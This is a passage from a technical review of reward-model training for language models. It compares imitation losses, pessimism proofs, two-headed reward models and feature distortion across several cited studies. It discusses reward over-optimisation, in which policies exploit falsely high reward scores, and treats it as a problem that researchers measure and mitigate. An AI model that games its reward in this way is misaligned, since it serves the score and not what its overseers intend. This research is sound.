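Cheng and colleagues recommend an imitation weight of 0.1 because they found that it preserved general accuracy while barely lowering domain accuracy. The drop in domain accuracy was small enough to be noise (82.90% against 83.07%), but in the final figures the weight preserved little general accuracy. Domain training without imitation lowered helpful and harmless accuracy by 0.8 points, and a weight of 0.1 recovered about a tenth of that. A weight of 1 recovered half, but domain accuracy fell by four points. On GPT-4-LLM, where forgetting was worst, both weights slightly increased it.

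Even the partial recovery at a weight of 1 may have occurred only because the network learned less about the new domain and so forgot less of the old one. Stopping the ranking training early might have worked as well. Using more varied data certainly sacrificed less domain accuracy. The model whose general stage included WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM pairs also ended at 72.4% on the helpful and harmless sets after domain training without imitation, and its domain accuracy was 82.2%, only 0.9 points below the best result.

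The domain results are also evidence against a simple version of the view that imitation rewards resemblance to preferred text. In these domains, the correct answer is the one that sounds like a poet or a manager, so a network that favoured the style of the chosen responses should have done well. But an imitation weight of 1 lowered performance by 6.4 points in literature and 5.4 in business. Imitation more likely caused these drops by interfering with the ranking gradient in the shared layers.

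### Imitation before the domain stage

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to that of Askell and colleagues, with imitation only in the general stage. General training with ranking alone raised average domain accuracy from 77.89% to 83.07%. Adding imitation at a weight of 0.1 or 1 reduced the later domain accuracy to about 82.0% or 81.7%. Accuracy on GPT-4-LLM after domain training fell much more, from 85.4% without imitation to 77.6% and 72.1%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that imitating the helpful and harmless responses pushed the network away from the kind of text in GPT-4-LLM.

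They do report that imitation at this stage better preserves helpful and harmless accuracy during domain training. In the final results, this is true only for an imitation weight of 0.1, which halved the drop in accuracy to 0.4 points. That model started lower, so it still finished slightly below the model trained without imitation (71.8% against 72.0%).

Imitation before any preference training also appeared to hurt the reward model. After the general and domain stages, a reward model built on Alpaca, the imitation-trained version of LLaMA, reached 80.35% in the domains, against 83.07% for plain LLaMA. Without the general stage, the two versions were nearly equal, at 77.91% and 77.89%. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that Alpaca over-fitted to the imitated text, because if imitation had simply damaged its representations, the damage should have appeared there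 too. Alpaca seems instead to have gained less from general preference training. It started that stage ahead on WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, but LLaMA caught up.

The domain data also complicates the comparison because its questions come from Alpaca's own training set, and its ordinary answers are the responses Alpaca learned to imitate. Those answers are the rejected responses in a quarter of the domain pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Alpaca would have done on domains built from questions outside its training set.

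### What the network imitates

The idea that imitation lowers accuracy on the current task but preserves it on others only partly reconciles the two studies. It fits the results of Askell and colleagues, where the benefit appeared on later tasks, and roughly fits the domain stage in Cheng and colleagues at a weight of 1. It doesn't fit their general stage, where imitation lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar tests and then on the new domains.

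A narrower account fits better, in which an imitation loss maintains the network's ability to predict the kind of text it imitates. This helps later only if the text is varied or resembles the later task. Askell and colleagues used millions of forum posts and encyclopedia passages, probably including the worse text in each pair, while Cheng and colleagues used only the preferred responses from 91,000 chat pairs. Imitating narrow text can itself cause forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning of a policy on a new task, which uses the same kind of loss, erased more of its earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did, and that forgetting grew with the KL divergence that training produced. Reward models may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason why a loss that makes a policy forget should protect a reward model's shared layers.

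An experiment in *GRAM* gives some direct evidence that the choice of text matters. The researchers first trained the network to generate pairs of responses, without any indication of which was better, and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries:

| Text imitated in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general response pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
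| 100,000 general response pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

The closer the text was to the later task, the more it helped. Imitation without any ranking was clearly useful here, whereas it did nothing for Askell and colleagues. The type of reward model may explain the difference. *GRAM* compares two responses through the language head, so generating pairs of responses is closer to its final task than to that of a network with a separate reward head. The result supports the narrower account, but only for that design. Researchers could test it for a two-headed model by keeping the preference pairs fixed and changing only the imitated text, for instance by mixing general writing into the domain stage.

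*GRAM* also tests adding an imitation loss to an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000 pairs. Accuracy on familiar pairs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones moved in the same direction, so the loss did not trade one for the other. With an 8-billion-parameter model, familiar accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.7%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark unlike the training data, rose from 74.1% to 77.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figures fell from 68.3% to 65.6% and from 72.8% to 71.2%.

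If the aim is to preserve what the pretrained network knows, there is also a way to do it without imitating anything. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalise the reward model for moving its hidden representations away from the copy's:

    L = L_preference + λ (D_a + D_b)

L_preference is the ranking loss adapted to labels that are probabilities, and D_a and D_b are the mean squared distances between the two models' representations of the tokens in each response. The penalty applies in the same way to both responses, so it gives no advantage to the preferred wording.

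Le and colleagues tested a penalty meant to preserve a model's representations. They used 8-billion-parameter models that learned from the labels of a much smaller reward model, with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each model was trained on one dataset and then tested on the others with the same theme. The penalty produced the best or joint-best accuracy gain in 41 of 60 comparisons across familiar and unfamiliar data. For models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, it increased their lead over the small teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. However, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty scored 2.61 points below its teacher on the same Anthropic data. Le and colleagues did not compare the penalty with an imitation loss, so their results support preserving representations but do not show whether imitation does this as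 well.

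## The argument that imitation makes a reward model cautious

One reason to add an imitation loss is to preserve what a pretrained network knows. Another is a mathematical argument that the loss guards against over-optimisation, because it can lower the scores of responses that the preference pairs give no information about. Researchers call this caution pessimism. Liu, Lu and colleagues (*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, 2024) and Cen, Mei and colleagues (*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, 2024) worked out the argument for DPO at about the same time. Yang and colleagues then used it to motivate their two-headed reward model.

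### A penalty on exploitable rewards

The ranking loss measures errors only on the pairs in the dataset. A response outside those pairs can have any score without changing the loss. If that score is high, a policy trained on the scores may learn to write the response. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this neglect of uncertainty a major caveat of the standard method.

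One remedy is to penalise a reward model for the reward that a policy could collect from it. For a reward function r and a policy π, let

    J(r, π) = average reward of π's responses − β KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model, also called the reference model. The reward model then minimises

    L_rank(r) + γ max over π of J(r, π)

The second term is the maximum reward any policy could obtain, weighted by γ. A mistakenly high score for a response raises this maximum. Lowering that score reduces the penalty, and does not increase the ranking loss if no pair contains the response.

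The policy that maximises J has a known form, which DPO also relies on:

    π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

    Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

    r(x, y) − β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z(x)

The left side is the reward of one response minus its contribution to the KL penalty. The right side does not contain y, so the left side has the same value for every response to a given prompt. The largest possible J is the average of the left side over prompts and over responses sampled from π*, so it equals the average of β log Z(x) over prompts.

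### Choosing a zero point

The objective as written has no minimum. Subtracting 1,000 from every score leaves the ranking loss unchanged but lowers every policy's score by 1,000, so the objective falls by 1,000γ. We can repeat this subtraction indefinitely. We therefore need to fix a zero point for the scores, and we can choose any, since the choice doesn't affect the ranking loss.

Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a fixed distribution of responses, which they call the calibration policy. Liu and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting the average reward of a "baseline policy" inside J. Either policy can be the distribution of chosen responses in the dataset.

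With this choice, the penalty becomes an imitation loss. Because the left side of the last equation is the same for every response, we can average it over the chosen responses instead of those that π* writes. Their average reward is zero, which leaves

    γ max J = −γβ × average of log(π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen))

The reference model is fixed, so its log-probability is constant during training. The remaining term is −γβ log π*(chosen), which is the imitation loss with weight γβ.

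### Three responses, one of them unseen

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. A is the chosen response, B is the rejected one, and no pair contains C. A has a score of 0 and B has a score of −1. C is a bad response, but the network gives it a score of 2, perhaps because it is long. The table shows what changes if C's score falls.

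| Score of C | Ranking loss | π*(A) | π*(C) | Largest J | Imitation loss, −log π*(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.114 | 0.844 | 1.071 | 2.170 |
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.422 | 0.422 | −0.237 | 0.862 |
| −2 | 0.313 | 0.665 | 0.090 | −0.691 | 0.408 |

The ranking loss is the same in every row, even though the best policy for the first row's scores writes the bad response 84% of the time. The last two columns always differ by 1.099, a constant set by the reference model, so reducing the imitation loss reduces the penalty by the same amount.

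The derivative of the penalty with respect to C's score is γπ*(C), so the penalty pushes the score down hardest when the policy would write C most often, and less as the score falls. Nothing in this example counteracts the penalty, so training would lower C's score without limit. In a real network, responses share parameters, so lowering C's score may change score differences that the pairs support, which raises the ranking loss. The penalty contains no measure of uncertainty. It mainly affects unsupported scores because the ranking loss counteracts changes to the supported ones.

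Liu and colleagues give a similar example for DPO, with a single pair in which response a beat response b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy never writes b, however it divides the remaining probability between a and an unseen response c. A policy that writes c half the time therefore has the same DPO loss as one that always writes a. With the imitation loss added, only the policy that always writes a minimizes the combined loss.

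The imitation loss adds a safeguard that DPO's KL penalty doesn't provide. As Liu and colleagues point out, the penalty's coefficient, β, only scales the size of each example's gradient in DPO. That gradient always raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The imitation loss changes the gradient's direction by adding a term that raises the chosen response's log-probability on its own.

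### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove their main theorem for a slightly different problem, in which the policy comes first. For each policy, an adversary picks the reward function that minimises the ranking loss plus γ times the policy's advantage over the baseline, after the KL penalty. The learned policy is the one with the best result in this worst case. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected true reward falls short of any competing policy π by at most

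    [√6 (1 + e^R)² (K² + 1) ι + 4 KL(π, π_ref)] / (4√N)

Here N is the number of pairs, and ι grows slowly with the variety of candidate reward functions and with the confidence required. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that all rewards lie between 0 and R.

The coverage coefficient K, which must be finite, is the largest ratio between two errors that any candidate reward function can make. The numerator is the candidate's average error about how much better the competing policy's responses are than the baseline's. The denominator is its root-mean-square error on score differences between paired responses like those in the dataset. In the three-response example, a candidate can be exactly right about A and B but wrong about C, so K is infinite for a policy that always writes C. K is zero for a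 policy that always writes A when A is also the baseline. The learned policy should therefore come close to A's quality, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find C if C is excellent.

The data need to cover only the competing policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this kind of guarantee the gold standard, because methods without pessimism typically need data that cover every policy under consideration. Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds for new prompts only if the training prompts cover them too. If a type of prompt is more common in use than in training, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the difference in frequency, measured as a ratio.

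The bound is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many pairs halve it. Its constants are too large for it to predict results on real datasets. Even without the KL term, if R is 5 and both K and ι are 1, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only with more than about 30 million pairs. The theorem also sets γ and β each proportional to 1/√N, so the imitation weight γβ is proportional to 1/N. A developer who followed this rule would cut the weight a hundredfold when the dataset grew a hundredfold, so the theorem does not justify keeping the weight fixed as the dataset grows.

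Cen and colleagues prove a similar rate under a stronger assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They measure the shortfall in reward after the KL penalty, while Liu and colleagues measure it in reward alone. They also allow calibration policies other than the chosen responses. If the calibration policy is the reference model, the added term pulls the policy being trained back towards it.

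Cen and colleagues also reverse the sign of the term for online training, in which the policy generates new responses and these receive new preference labels. Training then favours reward functions that allow a high J, and the policy moves away from the calibration policy. Because new labels are available, trying C is a good way to check whether its high score is right. The argument for caution therefore depends on the dataset being fixed.

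Cen and colleagues tested their pessimistic method in simulations with fixed datasets and 10 or 50 possible responses. Averaged over 50 runs, it came closer to the best policy than fitting the reward by maximum likelihood alone. They used the reference model as the calibration policy, so the result supports pessimism in general more than it supports imitating chosen responses.

### A gap in the proof for neural networks

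In the theorem's problem, the policy is chosen first, and then the worst-case reward function for that policy. The imitation loss comes from the reverse order, in which training picks one reward function and the policy adapts to it. Liu and colleagues prove that both orders lead to the same policy under conditions that hold when the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. The functions that a neural network of a given size can represent do not generally form a convex set.

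Huang and colleagues show that the difference can matter, using an example with two candidate rewards, the first of which is the true one. At one prompt, both candidates assign 1/2 to a common response. The first assigns 1 to one rare response and 0 to another, and the second reverses these values. With a probability of at least 6%, no pair in the data contains either rare response. The two candidates then fit the data equally well and have the same penalty, so training may select the false one. For small β, the policy then favours the rare response whose true reward is 0.

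Choosing the policy first avoids this mistake, because each rare response is worth 0 under one of the candidates and the common response therefore has the highest worst-case value. A convex set would avoid it too, because the average of the two candidates gives both rare responses a value of 1/2 and has a lower penalty than either candidate. The example shows that Liu and colleagues' guarantee does not extend automatically to DPO with imitation in a neural network. It does not show how often this failure happens in practice, and a large network can represent far more than two functions.

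### False high scores and deserved ones

The numbers in the table would not change if C were really the best of the three responses. The penalty lowers a deserved high score as much as a false one, unless the pairs contain evidence that the score is deserved. That evidence can be indirect, for instance when C shares features with responses that won on other prompts.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two errors that can occur by chance when a response appears in few pairs. A poor response may win its only comparison, or a good one may lose. The paper studies both with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1.

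For the first error, they tested their own method, which combines a relative of DPO with an imitation loss averaged over tokens. It found the best policy despite the misleading win, and with 1,000 pairs, an imitation coefficient of about 0.005 was enough. DPO without imitation can fail on the same problem.

Imitation did not fix the second error. In that example, the starting policy was already the best available, but the best response appeared in few pairs. For any imitation weight, DPO with imitation had about a 10% or greater chance of ending more than 0.1 points worse than the starting policy. Rashidinejad and Tian's own imitation term also failed here. They added a separate procedure that adjusts the labels of rarely seen pairs so that those pairs have little effect on training.

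Other methods try to measure uncertainty directly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the dataset. They correct for each policy's overall scale, then use the lowest probability that any policy gives a response. A response outside the data can still score high if all the policies give it a high score.

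Barla and colleagues also object that Liu and colleagues need a baseline policy that the data cover well, which can be hard to obtain when the responses come from proprietary models with hidden probabilities. This objection seems weaker when the chosen responses serve as the baseline, because the imitation loss needs only samples.

Pessimism can also help without imitation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model directly to be pessimistic. Policies trained on that model's scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, while the original reward model could be exploited without the penalty.

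### When the chosen responses are mediocre or mislabelled

The baseline has to be covered by the data, but it does not have to be a good response. In the earlier example, annotators chose the more courteous of two wrong answers about Australia's capital. The network may still give "Canberra" a high score because it has learned from other pairs that true answers win. With the courteous wrong answer as the baseline, the penalty lowers the correct answer's score relative to it, and only the ranking loss on other pairs can counteract this. Mediocre chosen responses therefore make the penalty more harmful, because more of the responses scored above them really are better.

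When a label is wrong, the ranking loss pushes the worse response's score above the better one's, and the imitation loss makes the worse response more likely. If annotators compare the same two responses many times and most choose correctly, the model can still learn the right order, but imitation changes the size of the gap between the scores. Suppose annotators choose A over B 80% of the time and the reference model gives the two equal probability. The ranking loss is lowest when A scores 1.386 higher than B. The imitation loss is lowest when π* writes A four times as often as B, which requires a gap of only 1.386β, or 0.139 if β is 0.1. The order is still correct, and the smaller gap makes the reward model less confident in labels that are partly noise.

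In most preference datasets, however, each pair of responses has only one label, so there are no other labels to correct a mistake. Yang and colleagues expect the regulariser to help more when a dataset contains wrong labels. The derivation only partly supports this, because the imitation loss treats a wrongly chosen response exactly like a correctly chosen one.

### One model or two heads

The argument works only if the probability in the imitation loss comes from π*, the policy that the reward function determines. This condition holds exactly in DPO, because the policy's probabilities define the implicit reward. Making the chosen response more likely takes probability from other responses, which lowers their implicit rewards relative to the chosen one.

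A two-headed reward model has no such link. Its language head could give C a probability of 0.01 while its reward head still scores C two points above A. The imitation loss would be low even though a policy trained on the reward head's scores would write C most of the time. Yang and colleagues say that they "relax" the relationship between the two heads and rely on the shared layers to create some correlation. The theorem therefore does not apply to their model.

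There is an exact version for a separate reward head, which Yang and colleagues also derive:

    L_rank − γ r(chosen) + γβ log Z

It needs no language head, but Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Z can be estimated from samples of the reference model's responses, but the estimate is most likely to fail when the penalty matters most. If β is 0.1, a chosen response scores 0 and an unseen response scores 2, then exp(r/β) for the unseen response is about 485 million. Even if the reference model generates that response only once in a million attempts, it adds 485 to Z, while all responses that score 0 together add at most 1. A sample of 1,000 responses would almost certainly miss the unseen response.

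## Reward models that keep their language head

The theorem about pessimism does not cover a reward model with two heads, so the case for adding an imitation loss to one has to rest on experiments. Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed ones. Their Generalizable Reward Model keeps the pretrained network's language head and adds a reward head. They include a second loss mainly to protect the shared layers from the reward head, which starts from random weights.

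### How a new head can damage the shared layers

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this problem in image recognition and called it feature distortion (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022). Features are the components of the hidden representation.

A small example modeled on theirs shows the mechanism. Suppose the right output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced a feature equal to this sum. The head multiplies the feature by one number, which should be 1 but starts at 3. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0.

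| | Head | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After training only the head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After training everything | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 2.85 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly. Full training does so mostly by shrinking the coefficient of x₁, because a large head produces a large gradient for that coefficient. The coefficient of x₂ gets no gradient, so the output for the unfamiliar input (0, 1) is nearly three times too high.

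On ten image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar images and 59% on unfamiliar ones, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. To fix this, they trained the head first and then the whole network, which beat ordinary full training by 1 point on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones. Full training's disadvantage on unfamiliar images depended on good pretrained features and a large difference between training and test images. Without those conditions, full training could be better on both kinds of image.

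Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in reward models. They trained the models on 8,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of preference data, and tested them on new pairs from that collection and on two unfamiliar sets. HHH-Alignment contains pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Model trained on 8,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
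|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen shared layers | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| Full training, ranking loss only | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Two heads, with imitation | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

Full training did worse than frozen layers on HHH-Alignment, as expected from feature distortion, but the two were level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, full training was ahead on both sets. Distortion, at least in this form, therefore seems to be a problem of small datasets. The two-headed model did best on all three sets, but it was not compared with training the reward head first, a remedy that takes little compute and needs no language head.

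### Two heads and a choice of added losses

The two-headed model minimises

    L = (1 − α) L_rank + α L_reg

where L_reg acts on the language head. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of it, with π for the language head's probabilities and β = 0.1:

    DPO:                    −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))
    DPO without reference:  −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)))
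    Imitation:              −log σ(β log π(chosen))

All three used α = 0.01, but they affect the shared layers with different strengths, so comparing them at the same α partly compares those strengths. For a long response, the imitation version pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a gradient weight of almost exactly β throughout training. The DPO version starts at half that weight and weakens as the network learns to separate the two responses. It also pushes the rejected response down equally hard, so much of the gradient cancels where the responses share wording.

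The main experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, which learned through LoRA's small added matrices. In this table, accuracies are in per cent, UF is Unified-Feedback and HHH is HHH-Alignment:

| Added loss | UF, 400K pairs | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | UF, 40K pairs | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| None, average of three models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
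| DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| Imitation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the choice among the three added losses hardly mattered. With 40,000, imitation worked best, and on both unfamiliar test sets the resulting model beat a ranking-only model trained on ten times as many pairs. Accuracy on familiar data rose too, so the loss did not simply keep the network from learning the preferences.

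How reliable these numbers are depends on the test sets. Unified-Feedback has 8,000 test pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. HHH-Alignment, where the gains look largest, has only 221 pairs in four subsets. (The accuracies that *GRAM* lists for GPT-4 on three of the subsets, 96.6%, 91.5% and 82.0%, match 56 of 58, 54 of 59 and 50 of 61 pairs.) Yang and colleagues report the average over the subsets, which has a standard error of about 3 points when it is near 75%. The gains of 6.4 and 8.4 points are probably real. The 3.7 points by which frozen layers beat full training in the 8,000-pair test could easily be chance.

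A difference in reward heads also weakens the comparison. The two-headed model's default reward head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, while the ranking-only baseline has a single linear layer. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs according to *reWordBench* (2025), Yang and colleagues also tested a two-headed model with a linear reward head, which removes the difference.

| Base model and training pairs | Ranking only | With imitation, linear reward head |
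|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400K | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 40K | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 400K | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 40K | 68.2% | 78.3% |

So the gain does not come from the bigger head. The ten points in the last row call for some caution, though, because about six of them come from reasoning, one of the four categories averaged, and reasoning scores varied widely in these experiments. Among the two-headed Gemma models trained on 40,000 pairs, they ranged from 51.2% to 77.0% depending on the regulariser and the head. Label smoothing, which only softens the preference labels in the ranking loss, raised the Mistral model's reasoning score from 57.9% to 79.7%.

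Yang and colleagues also trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a larger public dataset. The resulting model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an existing reward model trained from the same base model on the same data. A different group trained the existing model, so other training choices may explain some of the gap.

### A narrow range of useful weights

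Since the modified loss is about a tenth of the plain summed one, α = 0.01 should act like a plain weight of 0.001. Yang and colleagues tested the plain loss at two weights:

| Weight on the plain loss | Roughly equivalent α | HHH, 400K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 400K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ranking-only baseline) | 0 | 73.4% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
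| 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 72.8% |

The weight of 0.001 performs as well as or slightly better than the modified loss at its default, as expected from the arithmetic. Raising the weight to 0.005 removed most of the gain on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, though the MT-Bench score rose with the smaller dataset. In a separate sweep of the modified loss, α = 0.1 did clearly worse on unfamiliar pairs than values between 0 and 0.1. The linear head needed an even smaller α of 0.001. Yang and colleagues scored this sweep on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which they also used for their main results, so the default may be slightly overfitted to those sets.

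A narrow range of useful weights might explain why Cheng and colleagues, who tried weights of 0.1 and 1, found that imitation lowered accuracy on unfamiliar pairs. If their code summed the loss over tokens, even the smaller weight was a hundred times too high. If it averaged the loss, a weight of 0.1 equals a summed weight of about 0.0005 for a 190-token response, which lies between the values Yang and colleagues chose for their two kinds of head. In that case the explanation has to be something else, possibly the base model, since Cheng and colleagues started from plain LLaMA and Yang and colleagues from models that already had chat training.

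### Imitating text that nobody preferred

An imitation loss on chosen responses keeps the shared layers good at predicting text and also exposes them to preferred responses. In the paper's most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the chosen responses in the imitation loss with samples from RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset of web pages, scientific papers and books. They used as many samples as there were preference pairs and left the ranking loss unchanged.

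| Text imitated | UF, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | UF, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Generic text | 73.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Chosen responses | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, imitating generic text instead of the chosen responses gave nine tenths of the gain on HHH-Alignment and a larger gain on MT-Bench. Generic text, such as a page from a physics paper, contains no information about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. It also doesn't answer any of the prompts, so the argument about pessimism doesn't apply to it. The simplest explanation for the benefit is that imitating text preserves the network's knowledge of language.

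With 40,000 pairs, generic text gave almost the whole gain on MT-Bench and about three quarters of the gain on familiar pairs, but only half the gain on HHH-Alignment. The chosen responses may therefore provide an extra benefit, but the evidence is mainly a 4.2-point difference on HHH-Alignment, a test of 221 pairs.

The extra benefit, if it is real, may come from practice at predicting chatbot answers to the training prompts, rather than from people having preferred those answers. Such practice could help the model learn more from a small dataset. Yang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that preference data may better match the prompts and responses a reward model has to judge. Training the model to imitate the rejected responses instead would test this, because they answer the same prompts in much the same format. If they helped as much as the chosen ones, the benefit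 would not depend on the quality of the responses. In the pretraining experiment in *GRAM*, pairs of responses without preference labels helped more the closer they were to the final task, which supports the same explanation for a different kind of reward model.

The two losses may also have differed in strength. The modified loss sums log-probabilities over a whole text, so if the RedPajama samples were longer than the chosen responses, the same α made their loss larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the plain loss was five times too strong, so a better-tuned weight for generic text could have closed some of the gap.

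Another variant kept the preference for chosen responses and dropped the text prediction. The exact pessimistic loss for a separate reward head includes a term that raises the scores of chosen responses. Yang and colleagues kept a version of that term, left out the intractable log Z, and trained a single-headed model on

    L_rank − γ log σ(r(chosen))

With 40,000 pairs, this did not help. HHH-Alignment accuracy was 70.0% against the baseline's 70.3%, and RewardBench accuracy was 63.2% against 64.5%. With 400,000 pairs, it gained about a point and a half on each of those sets and lost about half a point on the other two. This is unsurprising, because a network can reduce the new term by adding the same constant to every score, which changes no ranking. The result shows that favouring the chosen responses in the loss is not enough, and the successful versions all had a language head predicting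 tokens.

Razin and colleagues offer a reason why well-preserved representations should improve ranking. Consider one training step that updates only a linear reward head, with learning rate η. The score of some third response z changes by

    η s (h_chosen − h_rejected) · h_z

where s is the probability that the model gives to the wrong ordering. Nothing in this expression refers to the words of z except through its representation. If the network represents "It's Canberra" much like "The capital is Canberra", a preference learned from one carries over to the other. In their theory, a model with a reward head can rank responses made of words it never met in training, provided the representations have this kind of structure. Pretraining supplies it, and a language loss plausibly helps to keep it. Yang and colleagues did not measure how far the representations moved, so this link between their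 accuracy gains and feature distortion remains an inference.

### Over-optimisation and wrong labels

A reward model that ranks fixed pairs better is not necessarily a better target for optimisation. To test this, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, in place of human judgement. They labelled 20,000 pairs with it and trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those labels. They then ran best-of-n selection on 1,000 held-out prompts, with n up to 405.

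For some ranking-only models, the gold score levelled off or fell once n passed about 150, while the scores the models themselves gave kept rising. For the two-headed models, the gold score kept rising across the whole range. With Mistral 7B as the base, the gold score reached about 1.5 above its starting point for the two-headed model and about 0.5 for the ranking-only model.

Reinforcement learning gave a sharper contrast. With the baseline reward models, gold scores began to fall early in training. With the two-headed models they rose along with the reward. Yang and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing held the policy near its starting point. That makes a severe test of a reward model, but it also exaggerates a problem that most recipes partly control. GPT-4o then compared the final policies on 100 prompts:

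| Base of the reward model | Two-headed model's policy better | Tie | Ranking-only model's policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68 | 5 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 73 | 6 | 21 |

A hundred prompts are enough to make differences this large convincing. But all the prompts came from Unified-Feedback, so these tests show resistance to over-optimisation on familiar requests and don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

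Yang and colleagues repeated the 2-billion-parameter tests after flipping a quarter of the labels at random. Most baselines over-optimised more severely, while the two-headed model's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards. The imitation loss helped even though, in each flipped pair, it copied the response that the gold model scored lower. This is easier to explain if the network benefits from predicting chatbot text in general than if it benefits from copying good answers. Random flips are the mildest kind of error, though. Human annotators make mistakes in consistent directions, such as favouring long answers, and an imitation loss would reproduce those preferences.

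### Adding DPO to the language head

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, arrived at almost the same architecture by a different route. They call the shared layers the "internal preference model" and the two heads the reward layer and the policy layer. In their view, a single comparison per pair gives the shared layers too little supervision, and a loss on the policy layer adds supervision at every token. They use

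    L = L_rank + 0.2 L_DPO

Since the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, *HAF-RM* is a test of keeping the language head and training it on preferences, without a pure imitation loss. Average accuracies over five preference datasets were:

| Base model | Ranking loss | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 69.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
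| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 73.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

The combined model has the best average each time, but the Mistral results are less persuasive than they look. All runs lasted 3,200 steps, and Liu, Shen and colleagues gave the combined Mistral models three times the learning rate of the ranking-only ones. They also observed that training on the ranking loss alone was slow, so the ranking-only Mistral models may have needed more steps. Phi-2 had the same learning rate in both cases, so its gain of 4.6 points is a more reliable comparison, though most of that gain came from two of the five datasets.

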